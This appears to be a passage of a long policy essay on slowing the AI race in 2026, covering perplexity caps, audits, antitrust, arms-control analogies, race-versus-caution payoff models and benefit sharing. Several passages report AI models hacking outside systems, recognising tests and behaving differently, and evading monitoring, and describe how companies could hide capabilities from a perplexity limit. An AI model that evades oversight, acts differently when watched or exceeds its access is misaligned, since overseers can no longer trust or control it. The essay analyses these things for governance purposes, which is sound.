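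Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero. A subtler trick might escape notice. If a model with a perplexity of 4 learned to give one correct token in a hundred a one-in-a-billion chance, its perplexity would rise to about 4.9. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

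Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap might therefore slow progress while making each new gain in capability more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, uses models whose parameters anyone can download to estimate how much a cap could slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best of these models overall. At that rate, 12 months of progress would take 23 months, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34. The true slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. The leading companies'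 private models also may not follow the same trend.

Meanwhile, researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that their companies weren't yet allowed to use fully. If a company broke the agreement, or everyone lifted the cap, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues think the cap would be worse than no cap only if that jump outweighed the time gained. They support the proposal if a reasonable third party administers it, and would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

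In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research and for serving customers. Someone would have to decide which work counts as capability research, and Westover and Sheffield would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

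Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures fill the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal, but models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Kaplan's objections make a strong case against relying on perplexity alone but a weaker one against including it, because a company would find it harder to evade several limits than one.

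### Checking the numbers and punishing a breach

A company could meet any of these limits on paper while developing a more advanced system in private. To address this, Amodei asks leading companies in his September essay to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

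This may be the most useful concrete promise of the year, because evaluators inside a company can notice a breach long before a product appears. It would reassure rivals only if the evaluators could report what they found without losing their jobs.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, also relies on audits. The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including oversight by independent boards and checks by outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only a start. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)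 both describe its commitments as voluntary.

In December, the White House added deadlines to the accord. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors can use such standards to check whether a company follows its procedures, but not whether it respects a shared limit on capability, because the accord doesn't contain one.

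Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives might have dismissed an auditor's warnings too if there were no penalty for ignoring them.

None of the companies' proposals includes a penalty. A law could add one, and the accord leaves room for future laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Congress hasn't passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, companies' main threat against a rival that breaks a promise is to start racing again themselves.

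### Permission to cooperate

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to hold back better AI models could look like such an agreement. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

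To win, the subscribers would need to show that the companies agreed to something, not just that several executives held similar opinions. This gives companies an incentive to stay vague, because a pact with a number, an auditor and a penalty would protect the public better than vague statements but would be much easier to attack in court.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to let the society ban such bidding, and said that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress.

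Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Each may be right about different measures. A company can publish its perplexity scores or admit evaluators on its own, but a common cap is harder to adopt without an agreement. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. US law also generally lets competitors lobby the government together, so *Pacing the Frontier* took one of the legally safer routes by asking the government to act.

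### A ban without inspectors

Countries have sometimes agreed to a ban without any way to check compliance. More than 180 have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

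The United States found the promise easy to make because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Diplomats later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

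The Biological Weapons Convention helped make biological weapons shameful, which probably discouraged some countries from seeking them. But it did not stop the Soviet Union, the rival the United States most needed it to stop. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make such weapons closely resembles the convention and might attract as many signatures. Countries would be much more tempted to break a limit on the pace of AI development, because advanced AI brings profits and military power, while few governments saw much use for biological weapons.

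AI agreements are easier to verify than biological weapons agreements in one way, because training the largest models takes huge data centres, whereas a biological weapons programme can hide inside a vaccine factory. However, inspectors can't measure a model's perplexity from outside a data centre. Agreements based on perplexity may therefore suit companies that already admit auditors, while governments that distrust each other might do better to limit computing power.

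### Preventing disaster or choosing a future

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

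Like the other proposals of 2026, the compact mainly concerns keeping AI safe and under control:

| Proposal | Preventing loss of control or misuse | Sharing benefits or shaping the future |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Hope for a much better future, with no request attached |
| Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators, bans on dangerous uses, testing, a speed limit | None among the measures that ABC News reports |
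| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None among the measures that Basu reports |
| OpenAI's essay, November | Capability limits tied to safeguards | Individual freedom and dispersed power as aims, with no rule for either |
| Manchester Compact, November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Beneficial use, as one of four subjects |

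The same leaders say more about good futures when they aren't proposing terms to their rivals. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists democratic control, individual empowerment and universal prosperity among OpenAI's five guiding principles, and suggests that governments may need new economic models to share the gains. In *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI says that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. But its November proposal to competitors contains only the two principles about limits and safeguards.

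This pattern, and that of international declarations, supports the claim that rivals find it easier to agree on what to avoid. In 2023, the United States, Britain and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which focused on AI risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. But the US government had changed between the two meetings, which may explain its refusal better than the statement's subject does.

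The evidence from 2026 is also weaker than it looks in the table. People who wanted to slow AI wrote several of these proposals, so the proposals' focus on danger is unsurprising. Companies may also leave out the sharing of benefits because it would cost them money, not because they disagree about what is good. The companies have agreed mostly on principles. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July statement and want to keep AI under human control, but they disagreed about what to measure when they turned to the details of a limit. A shared danger has made it easier to start negotiating, but it hasn't yet produced terms that would force anyone to stop.

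People don't entirely agree even on what the danger is. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman worries about losing control of AI, but also about people who respond by demanding that society "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship as much as a rogue AI will want to know who would enforce a limit before agreeing to it.

### The critics' case

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect their own position. Small competitors would find it harder to pay for auditors and safety teams, and customers would wait longer for better products. Basu reports that Anthropic hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI is seeking about $1.4 trillion, so both have much to protect. But a cap on only the most advanced models would restrain the leaders first and let others catch up. The suspicion is more convincing for costly rules that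 cover every developer, and lawmakers could exempt developers whose models are well below the limit.

Others ask why an industry that wants to slow down needs someone else to stop it. As ABC News points out, the leading companies could slow their own progress at any time. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still race without one, just as a factory owner can support a pollution law while continuing to pollute. But the company should be willing to name the rule it would accept. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's invitation to evaluators are evidence of sincerity because each required the company to give something up. Proposing a specific limit with a penalty for exceeding it would be much better evidence, and neither company has done so.

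The most serious objection concerns China. The White House doesn't want to lose its lead, and critics think it naive to expect a rival government to honour a limit that nobody can check. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a strong precedent for their view. Amodei acknowledges that China's cooperation would be hard to get, which is partly why the list of possible agreements begins with narrow bans, and Sutskever supports pacing only if it is international. These replies work for a limit that takes effect only once China has accepted it and inspectors can verify it, but they don't justify an indefinite limit on American companies alone, which would slow the most advanced systems only until Chinese developers caught up.

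## Winning the race or sharing its gains

Doubts about China lead some people to give up on limits and concentrate on winning. They argue that if advanced AI will let somebody shape the future, the right side has to get it first. Their opponents reply that a race is more likely to end in disaster than in a good victory. Much of the dispute depends on v, the value of a rival's safe victory on a scale where one's own safe victory is 1 and disaster is 0. Rivals can try to raise v by agreeing to share the winner's gains.

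### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky describes two ways of thinking about powerful AI. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is haste. People who adopt this frame want to build trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from putting a lot of money into AI, and persuade developers to think carefully before they publish or scale up their work. In the "competition" frame, the concern is who will make the decisions when AI starts to produce new technologies very quickly. Those who adopt it want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or in companies whose leaders seem wise.

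Advice that looks good in one frame often looks harmful in the other. Suppose a donor helps a careful American company finish its next model six months sooner. In the competition frame, this makes a good winner more likely. In the caution frame, it leaves safety researchers with six months less to work and gives every other developer a reason to hurry. If the donor instead persuades the company to wait, people in the competition frame will object that this helps whoever is in second place.

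Karnofsky took both frames seriously when he wrote the essay in 2021, but he feared that people would overrate competition. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, and people can get rich by speeding up AI. They also tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are.

The choice depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI do what people intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents thought there was less than a 5 percent chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others put it above 95 percent. Someone at the low end has little reason to fear moving fast, while someone at the high end may think it hardly matters who finishes first, because the AI would take control from any winner.

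The frames can also support the same policy. Karnofsky notes that a cautious person might favour moving fast now if that gave one country a large enough lead to take its time later.

### A lead to spend on care

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this strategy in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it for safety, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment or moving much of its computing power to safety research. If it were only two months ahead, it would not have time for this and would almost certainly rush.

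Aschenbrenner also expects the winner to have overwhelming military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. If superintelligent AI packed a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. A dictator with that lead could conquer other countries and use robot police that would never rebel to rule at home forever. Aschenbrenner's case for democracies rests on their ability to experiment and correct mistakes, so it doesn't require them to have the right values already.

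Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) presents a more recent version of the argument and compares two possible futures. In one, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese AI by 2028, and democracies have time to set rules for the technology. In the other, the two countries are nearly level, so companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would be most productive if the United States had a large lead.

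Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its account, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they are weaker evidence that an American company would keep control of a superintelligent system. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict.

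Most of Anthropic's proposals would slow China down rather than speed up the United States. It wants the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, prevent Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign data centres, and punish companies that train their models on the outputs of American models without permission. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. A country that can hold its rival back this way may not need to take more risks itself.

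### The break-even point

A simple formula shows what the two sides are trading off. Let d be the chance of disaster and w the chance that one's own side wins if there is no disaster. The value of a policy is then

(1 − d) × (w + (1 − w) × v).

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, v is 1 minus enmity. Suppose caution gives a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 30 percent chance of winning if disaster is avoided, while racing gives 25 and 70 percent. Then

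- caution is worth 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7v) = 0.27 + 0.63v
- racing is worth 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.525 + 0.225v

Racing and caution are worth the same when v, the value someone places on a rival's safe victory, is about 0.63. Racing is better when v is 0.3 (0.59 versus 0.46 for caution), and caution is better when v is 0.8 (0.77 versus 0.71 for racing).

Nobody knows the true inputs, and modest changes to them move the break-even point a long way:

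| Situation | Caution: d and w | Racing: d and w | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 and 0.3 | 0.25 and 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 0.10 and 0.3 | 0.40 and 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Racing adds little danger | 0.10 and 0.3 | 0.15 and 0.7 | 0.87 |
| The rival speeds up in response | 0.10 and 0.3 | 0.25 and 0.4 | 0.17 |
| The rival races whatever happens | 0.22 and 0.3 | 0.25 and 0.7 | 0.91 |
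| Chip controls hold the rival back | 0.10 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.7 | 0.33 |

The fourth and fifth rows explain much of the disagreement. If racing mainly provokes the rival to go faster, it adds little to the chance of winning. If the rival will race anyway, holding back does little to prevent disaster and probably lets the rival win. Both sides can therefore reason correctly from different beliefs about China.

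Even someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as disaster shouldn't always race. With v at 0 and the other starting figures unchanged, caution is better when racing carries more than a 61 percent chance of disaster. Some people would put v below 0 because they think permanent totalitarian rule would be worse than extinction, and they would accept an even higher risk of disaster to prevent it.

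A government and a philanthropist may also need different values of v. A Chinese victory could be terrible for the American government but less bad for humanity as a whole, and the same is true of an American victory for the Chinese government.

Racing looks better if a lead lets a country take more care. Suppose a country that gains a large lead and uses it to improve safety faces only a 10 percent chance of disaster and still has a 70 percent chance of winning. Racing for a lead is then better than caution for anyone who has any preference for their own side winning. But the leader might never feel far enough ahead to slow down. For someone with v at 0.8, racing for a lead is better than caution only if the leader is at least about 50 percent likely to use it to improve safety.

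### What the winner may not get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept many of the assumptions behind the case for racing and still conclude that it isn't in any country's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only one races: racer, other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each |
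| Add the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each |
| Doubt that winning brings dominance | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. A misaligned system might take over, or the people in charge of an obedient one might misuse it. Countries might go to war to stop a rival's project, a series of smaller shocks might end in collapse, or people might gradually hand over so much power to AI that they can't take it back. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first of these dangers, as in Karnofsky's ranking of transitions. If each of the five independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent. If racing doubled each risk to 10 percent, it would be about 41 percent.

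Supporters of fast development reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this may be true of technical research. But better models can't do much to speed up a treaty or a public debate about who should control AI. A developer that moves twice as fast has half as long to learn from each generation of models. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if the developer would lose too much by stopping.

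They doubt that the winner would dominate the loser, because a small lead may not be enough and a large one is hard to keep. Spies could steal the finished model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Only level five would keep out the most capable states.

A loser with nuclear weapons could also still defend itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even with AGI, a country couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never test the whole plan in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects that better sensors will find submarines and that swarms of tiny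 drones will disable launchers. The Gulf War can't settle this, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, v is higher than many supporters of racing assume, since the loser could still refuse the winner's demands.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends most on the benefits of cooperation. Before they add these benefits, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. Afterwards the game is a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in three. They caution that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. Their conclusion therefore depends on mutual restraint being better for each country than winning alone, which many supporters of racing deny.

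### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their own survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

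They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- It might hide its progress, which would be very hard for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but that would mean a close race in which nobody had a lead to spend on safety.

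Espionage creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the technology, the lead disappears. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Aschenbrenner would want the leading country to slow down at that point, but if it feared an attack, it might rush to finish instead.

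The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster race could be safer if it were also more open, because the greatest danger may be a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, replies in the same collection that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Races also encourage secrecy, so a race that is both fast and open may be hard to achieve.

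If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, it would also be harder to control. According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could gain such an advantage only if its AI improved extremely quickly, because otherwise others would catch up or interfere. But rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control.

Victory could even destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. The few officials or executives in charge of a superintelligent system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The break-even formula leaves out this risk because it gives every safe victory a value of 1. With v at 0.3 and the other starting figures, racing is no longer the better choice if haste and secrecy would reduce the value of victory by more than about a quarter.

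Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government could still rationally choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building the technology first if the United States holds back. Going ahead looks safer if a Chinese victory is no better for the United States than losing control, as the example assumes. But if China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, and the United States valued a safe Chinese victory more than 56 percent as much as its own survival, holding back would be better.

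### Would a rival keep an agreement?

Holding back is attractive only if the other side might do so too. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also know that whoever broke it first might gain a permanent advantage from a lead of just a few months.

Katzke and Futerman reply that this fear assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In their version of the game, each country gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so, so inspections would only have to make compliance somewhat believable. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the required confidence would rise to 50 percent. If it were worth less than racing alone, no amount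 of confidence would be enough.

They also think inspectors could check such an agreement, because the size of a project to build superintelligence would make it stand out, and countries could keep its data centres away from the computers their armies use. A ban on all military AI, they think, would be hopeless, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the RAND collection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could verify compliance only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry features, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that distinguish it from civilian AI.

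Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even a successful agreement to hold back might not last. It could give safety researchers more time but might not remove the need for their work.

People also disagree about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues don't think it is clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and suggest that American companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Anthropic describes the Chinese government as highly motivated to lead, and points to the tens of billions of dollars it has put into AI and chips. Both could be right, because a country can want a strong AI industry without risking everything to build superintelligence first. But such a country might change its plans if it came to believe its rival was racing.

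Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They call that case unrealistic because each side can influence the other. This is a reasonable reply to people who treat a race as inevitable, but it is less helpful to a government that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to race. Such a government needs to know how much its own restraint would lower that probability.

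Threats might also keep a rival from racing. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain some time but are unsure it would be safe. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

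The plan to win first and negotiate later has its own problem of trust. Rendall and colleagues say it isn't clear how Aschenbrenner expects the plan to work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then persuade China to accept American safety rules or overthrow its government with tolerable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. The voluntary White House accord is at best weak evidence to the contrary.

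### Making defeat less costly

If losing meant a smaller share of enormous benefits rather than permanent submission, both sides would have less reason to race. In the starting case, raising v from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the better choice from racing to caution. It also makes both policies more valuable, because losing is less bad.

But each side acts on its own estimate of v. An American promise to share reduces China's reason to race only if Chinese leaders believe it, and talk of domination makes it harder to believe. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give Beijing and Moscow clear reason to fear an American victory.

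In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause as a way to share the gains. An AI company would make a binding commitment in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output. Companies might agree because they would pay nothing unless they became far richer than any company today, and the promise could earn them goodwill now.

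Suppose the clause required a company to give away 20 percent of its profits above that level. If world output were $115 trillion and the company's profits were 3 percent of that, it would give away $460 billion a year, or about $56 for each person alive. The money would transform many poor people's lives if it went to them. It would do much less to reassure a rival government, which would also want to know who controlled the AI. The company's own government might also tax the profits first or take over the company.

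Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could make the total gains so large that fighting over shares would no longer make sense. If every group can get nearly everything it wants, each would gain little by taking the others' shares and would risk losing a lot in a conflict.

This argument relies on people getting less extra satisfaction from each additional dollar as they grow richer. Suppose two rivals each have half of today's wealth, and each doubling of its wealth gives a rival the same amount of extra satisfaction. They agree that the winner of the race will keep 90 percent of all future wealth and give the loser 10 percent. If a disaster would leave them no worse off than they are today, v is as follows:

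| Growth in total wealth | Loser's wealth compared with today | Winner's wealth compared with today | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 times | 18 times | 0.24 |
| 1,000 times | 200 times | 1,800 times | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 times | 200,000 times | 1,800,000 times | 0.85 |

With the starting break-even point of 0.63, each side would race if it expected wealth to grow tenfold, but not if it expected thousandfold growth. A real disaster would be much worse than the present, and that would raise v further. The calculation also assumes that AI can multiply everything people want, but there will still be only one Jerusalem and one island of Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler on the possibility that scarcity will largely disappear as a cause of conflict, but they also cite a paper by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal arguing that AI can't end scarcity.

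Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for policies that people with very different values would have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. They want to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone than they need to be, such as a race that wastes resources or destroys the prize. A higher ceiling on growth means that more would be lost in such a failure. AI might open up resources throughout space and give people on Earth far better health and much longer lives.

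One of their tests is especially relevant to a race. They reject any recommendation that would be undesirable if everyone followed it, even if each side had a strong reason to follow it. For example, if a situation gave two actors more reason to harm each other, neither would want both to follow the advice "attack each other more". "Race harder" seems to fail the same test when racing endangers both sides. But they also see a possible reason to let one actor gain a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if cooperation were failing catastrophically. This would strengthen the case for winning only if the actor could be trusted to use its power that way.

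A fair division of the future wouldn't satisfy everyone if it took too long to arrive. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who hope AI will extend their own lives may not want to wait. They would have more reason to support an agreement that shared medical advances early while delaying the most dangerous systems.

Sharing may also make an attack less likely. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, discusses one strategy of offering rivals technology or greater openness so that they prefer the existing situation to war. Even Aschenbrenner wants to offer other countries some of the benefits, as the United States did when it helped them use nuclear energy peacefully in return for not building bombs. But in his plan, the United States would make the offer from a position of military dominance.

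### Broken promises, relative power and endless wants

A winner might refuse to share once it no longer needed the loser's cooperation. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Superintelligence could shift the balance of power much further and faster.

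In the example where total wealth grows a thousandfold, suppose a broken promise would leave the loser no better off than a disaster would. With the starting figures, caution would then be the better choice for each side only if it thought its rival at least 89 percent likely to keep its word. If wealth grew a millionfold, 74 percent would be enough. Greater abundance lowers the trust required, but governments that spy on each other may not have even 74 percent confidence in each other's promises.

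Before anyone wins, rivals could reduce this problem by owning parts of each other's AI companies, placing data centres in each other's territory, or giving both governments a veto over the most powerful systems. Each country could then lose something by breaking the agreement, and would still hold something if its rival broke it. But these arrangements could also help the weaker side catch up or steal technology, so a leader that expects to win may refuse them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might eventually help countries make binding commitments, but that would be too late for commitments meant to prevent a race to build it.

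Abundance does less to restrain a government that mainly wants to be more powerful than its rival, because only one country can be the strongest, however large the total becomes. If a government cared only about being the strongest, sharing wealth would leave v at 0. If it cared equally about being the strongest and about its own wealth, v in the thousandfold example would fall from 0.71 to about 0.35, and it would race. Such a government might still value a guarantee that the winner couldn't invade it or change its political system. Many states want power largely for protection, so guarantees of security could matter more to them than money.

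Other actors might always want more. MacAskill and Assadi's collector of star systems, for example, could value the billionth as much as the first. To such an actor, a tenth of the total is worth only about a ninth as much as the winner's 90 percent, however large the total. To raise v to 0.63, the winner would have to promise about 39 percent, whereas in the thousandfold example 6 percent would be enough for someone whose satisfaction grows more slowly as they get richer.

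Two such actors could still gain from a bargain, because a disaster would leave nothing for either. Suppose a race has a 25 percent chance of disaster and, if disaster is avoided, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning everything. On average, the leader can expect 52.5 percent of the possible gains and its rival 22.5 percent. If sharing instead of racing cut the chance of disaster to 10 percent, both would do better under any split that promised the leader between 59 and 74 percent, provided each trusted the other to keep to it.

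## Dividing effort between the two aims over time

Even if rivals agree to share the gains, a foundation has to decide what to fund this year and what can wait. It could fund work on preventing catastrophe while the race lasts, and leave the question of how to secure the best outcome to people who will have more time to think about it.

### Safety first, then reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. The first is to reach existential security, which he describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security?*). The second is the Long Reflection, a period in which people debate what a good future would be before they do anything irreversible. The third is to achieve that future.

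Ord explains this order in *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He says people don't need to work out the nature of goodness now, because for the moment it is enough to avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst. Preventing extinction comes first because extinction is irreversible, and later generations can resume an unfinished debate about values.

As in Thorstad's model of repeated dangers, it matters whether risk stays low as well as whether it falls. Ord's best guess is that humanity has a one-in-six chance of not surviving this century. If the risk were the same in every century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. If the risk halved each century, it would have about a 70 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Ord wants society to stop creating new dangers as well as deal with existing ones, and to include the cost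 of managing the danger in the development of each new technology.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes supporters of the Long Reflection who propose lengths from "centuries (or more)" to a million years, and calls the idea spectacularly bad. One difficulty is that somebody would have to stop every country and company from making an irreversible move for all that time, and whoever had that power might not give it up. This objection is weaker for a reflection of only a few decades.

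In a race, the phases may also happen in the wrong order. Developers have to give an advanced AI some goals before anyone has worked out which goals are best, and a government with a lead may entrench itself while the danger continues. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion that Tremlett hosted in 2025, MacAskill said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who had not thought about it much, had the gut reaction that extinction was at least as likely. If MacAskill is right, people who put off work on F may never get the chance to do it. If lock-in is unlikely, Ord's order makes more sense, because changes to values and institutions might fade.

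### Leaving the choice to survivors

The idea that survivors can decide later resembles what economists call option value. According to *Option value*, Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry developed one form of the concept in 1974. When people expect to learn more, they have a reason to avoid choices they can't undo. Extinction can't be undone, so even someone who doubts that the future will be good might want humanity to survive and find out.

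Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and nobody can yet tell which. Carrying on regardless has an expected value of 0, the same as extinction. But if survivors could find out and would stop in the bad case, for instance by deciding not to settle space, survival would be worth 0.5. Let p be the chance that people in a bad future would really stop. Survival is then worth

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5p.

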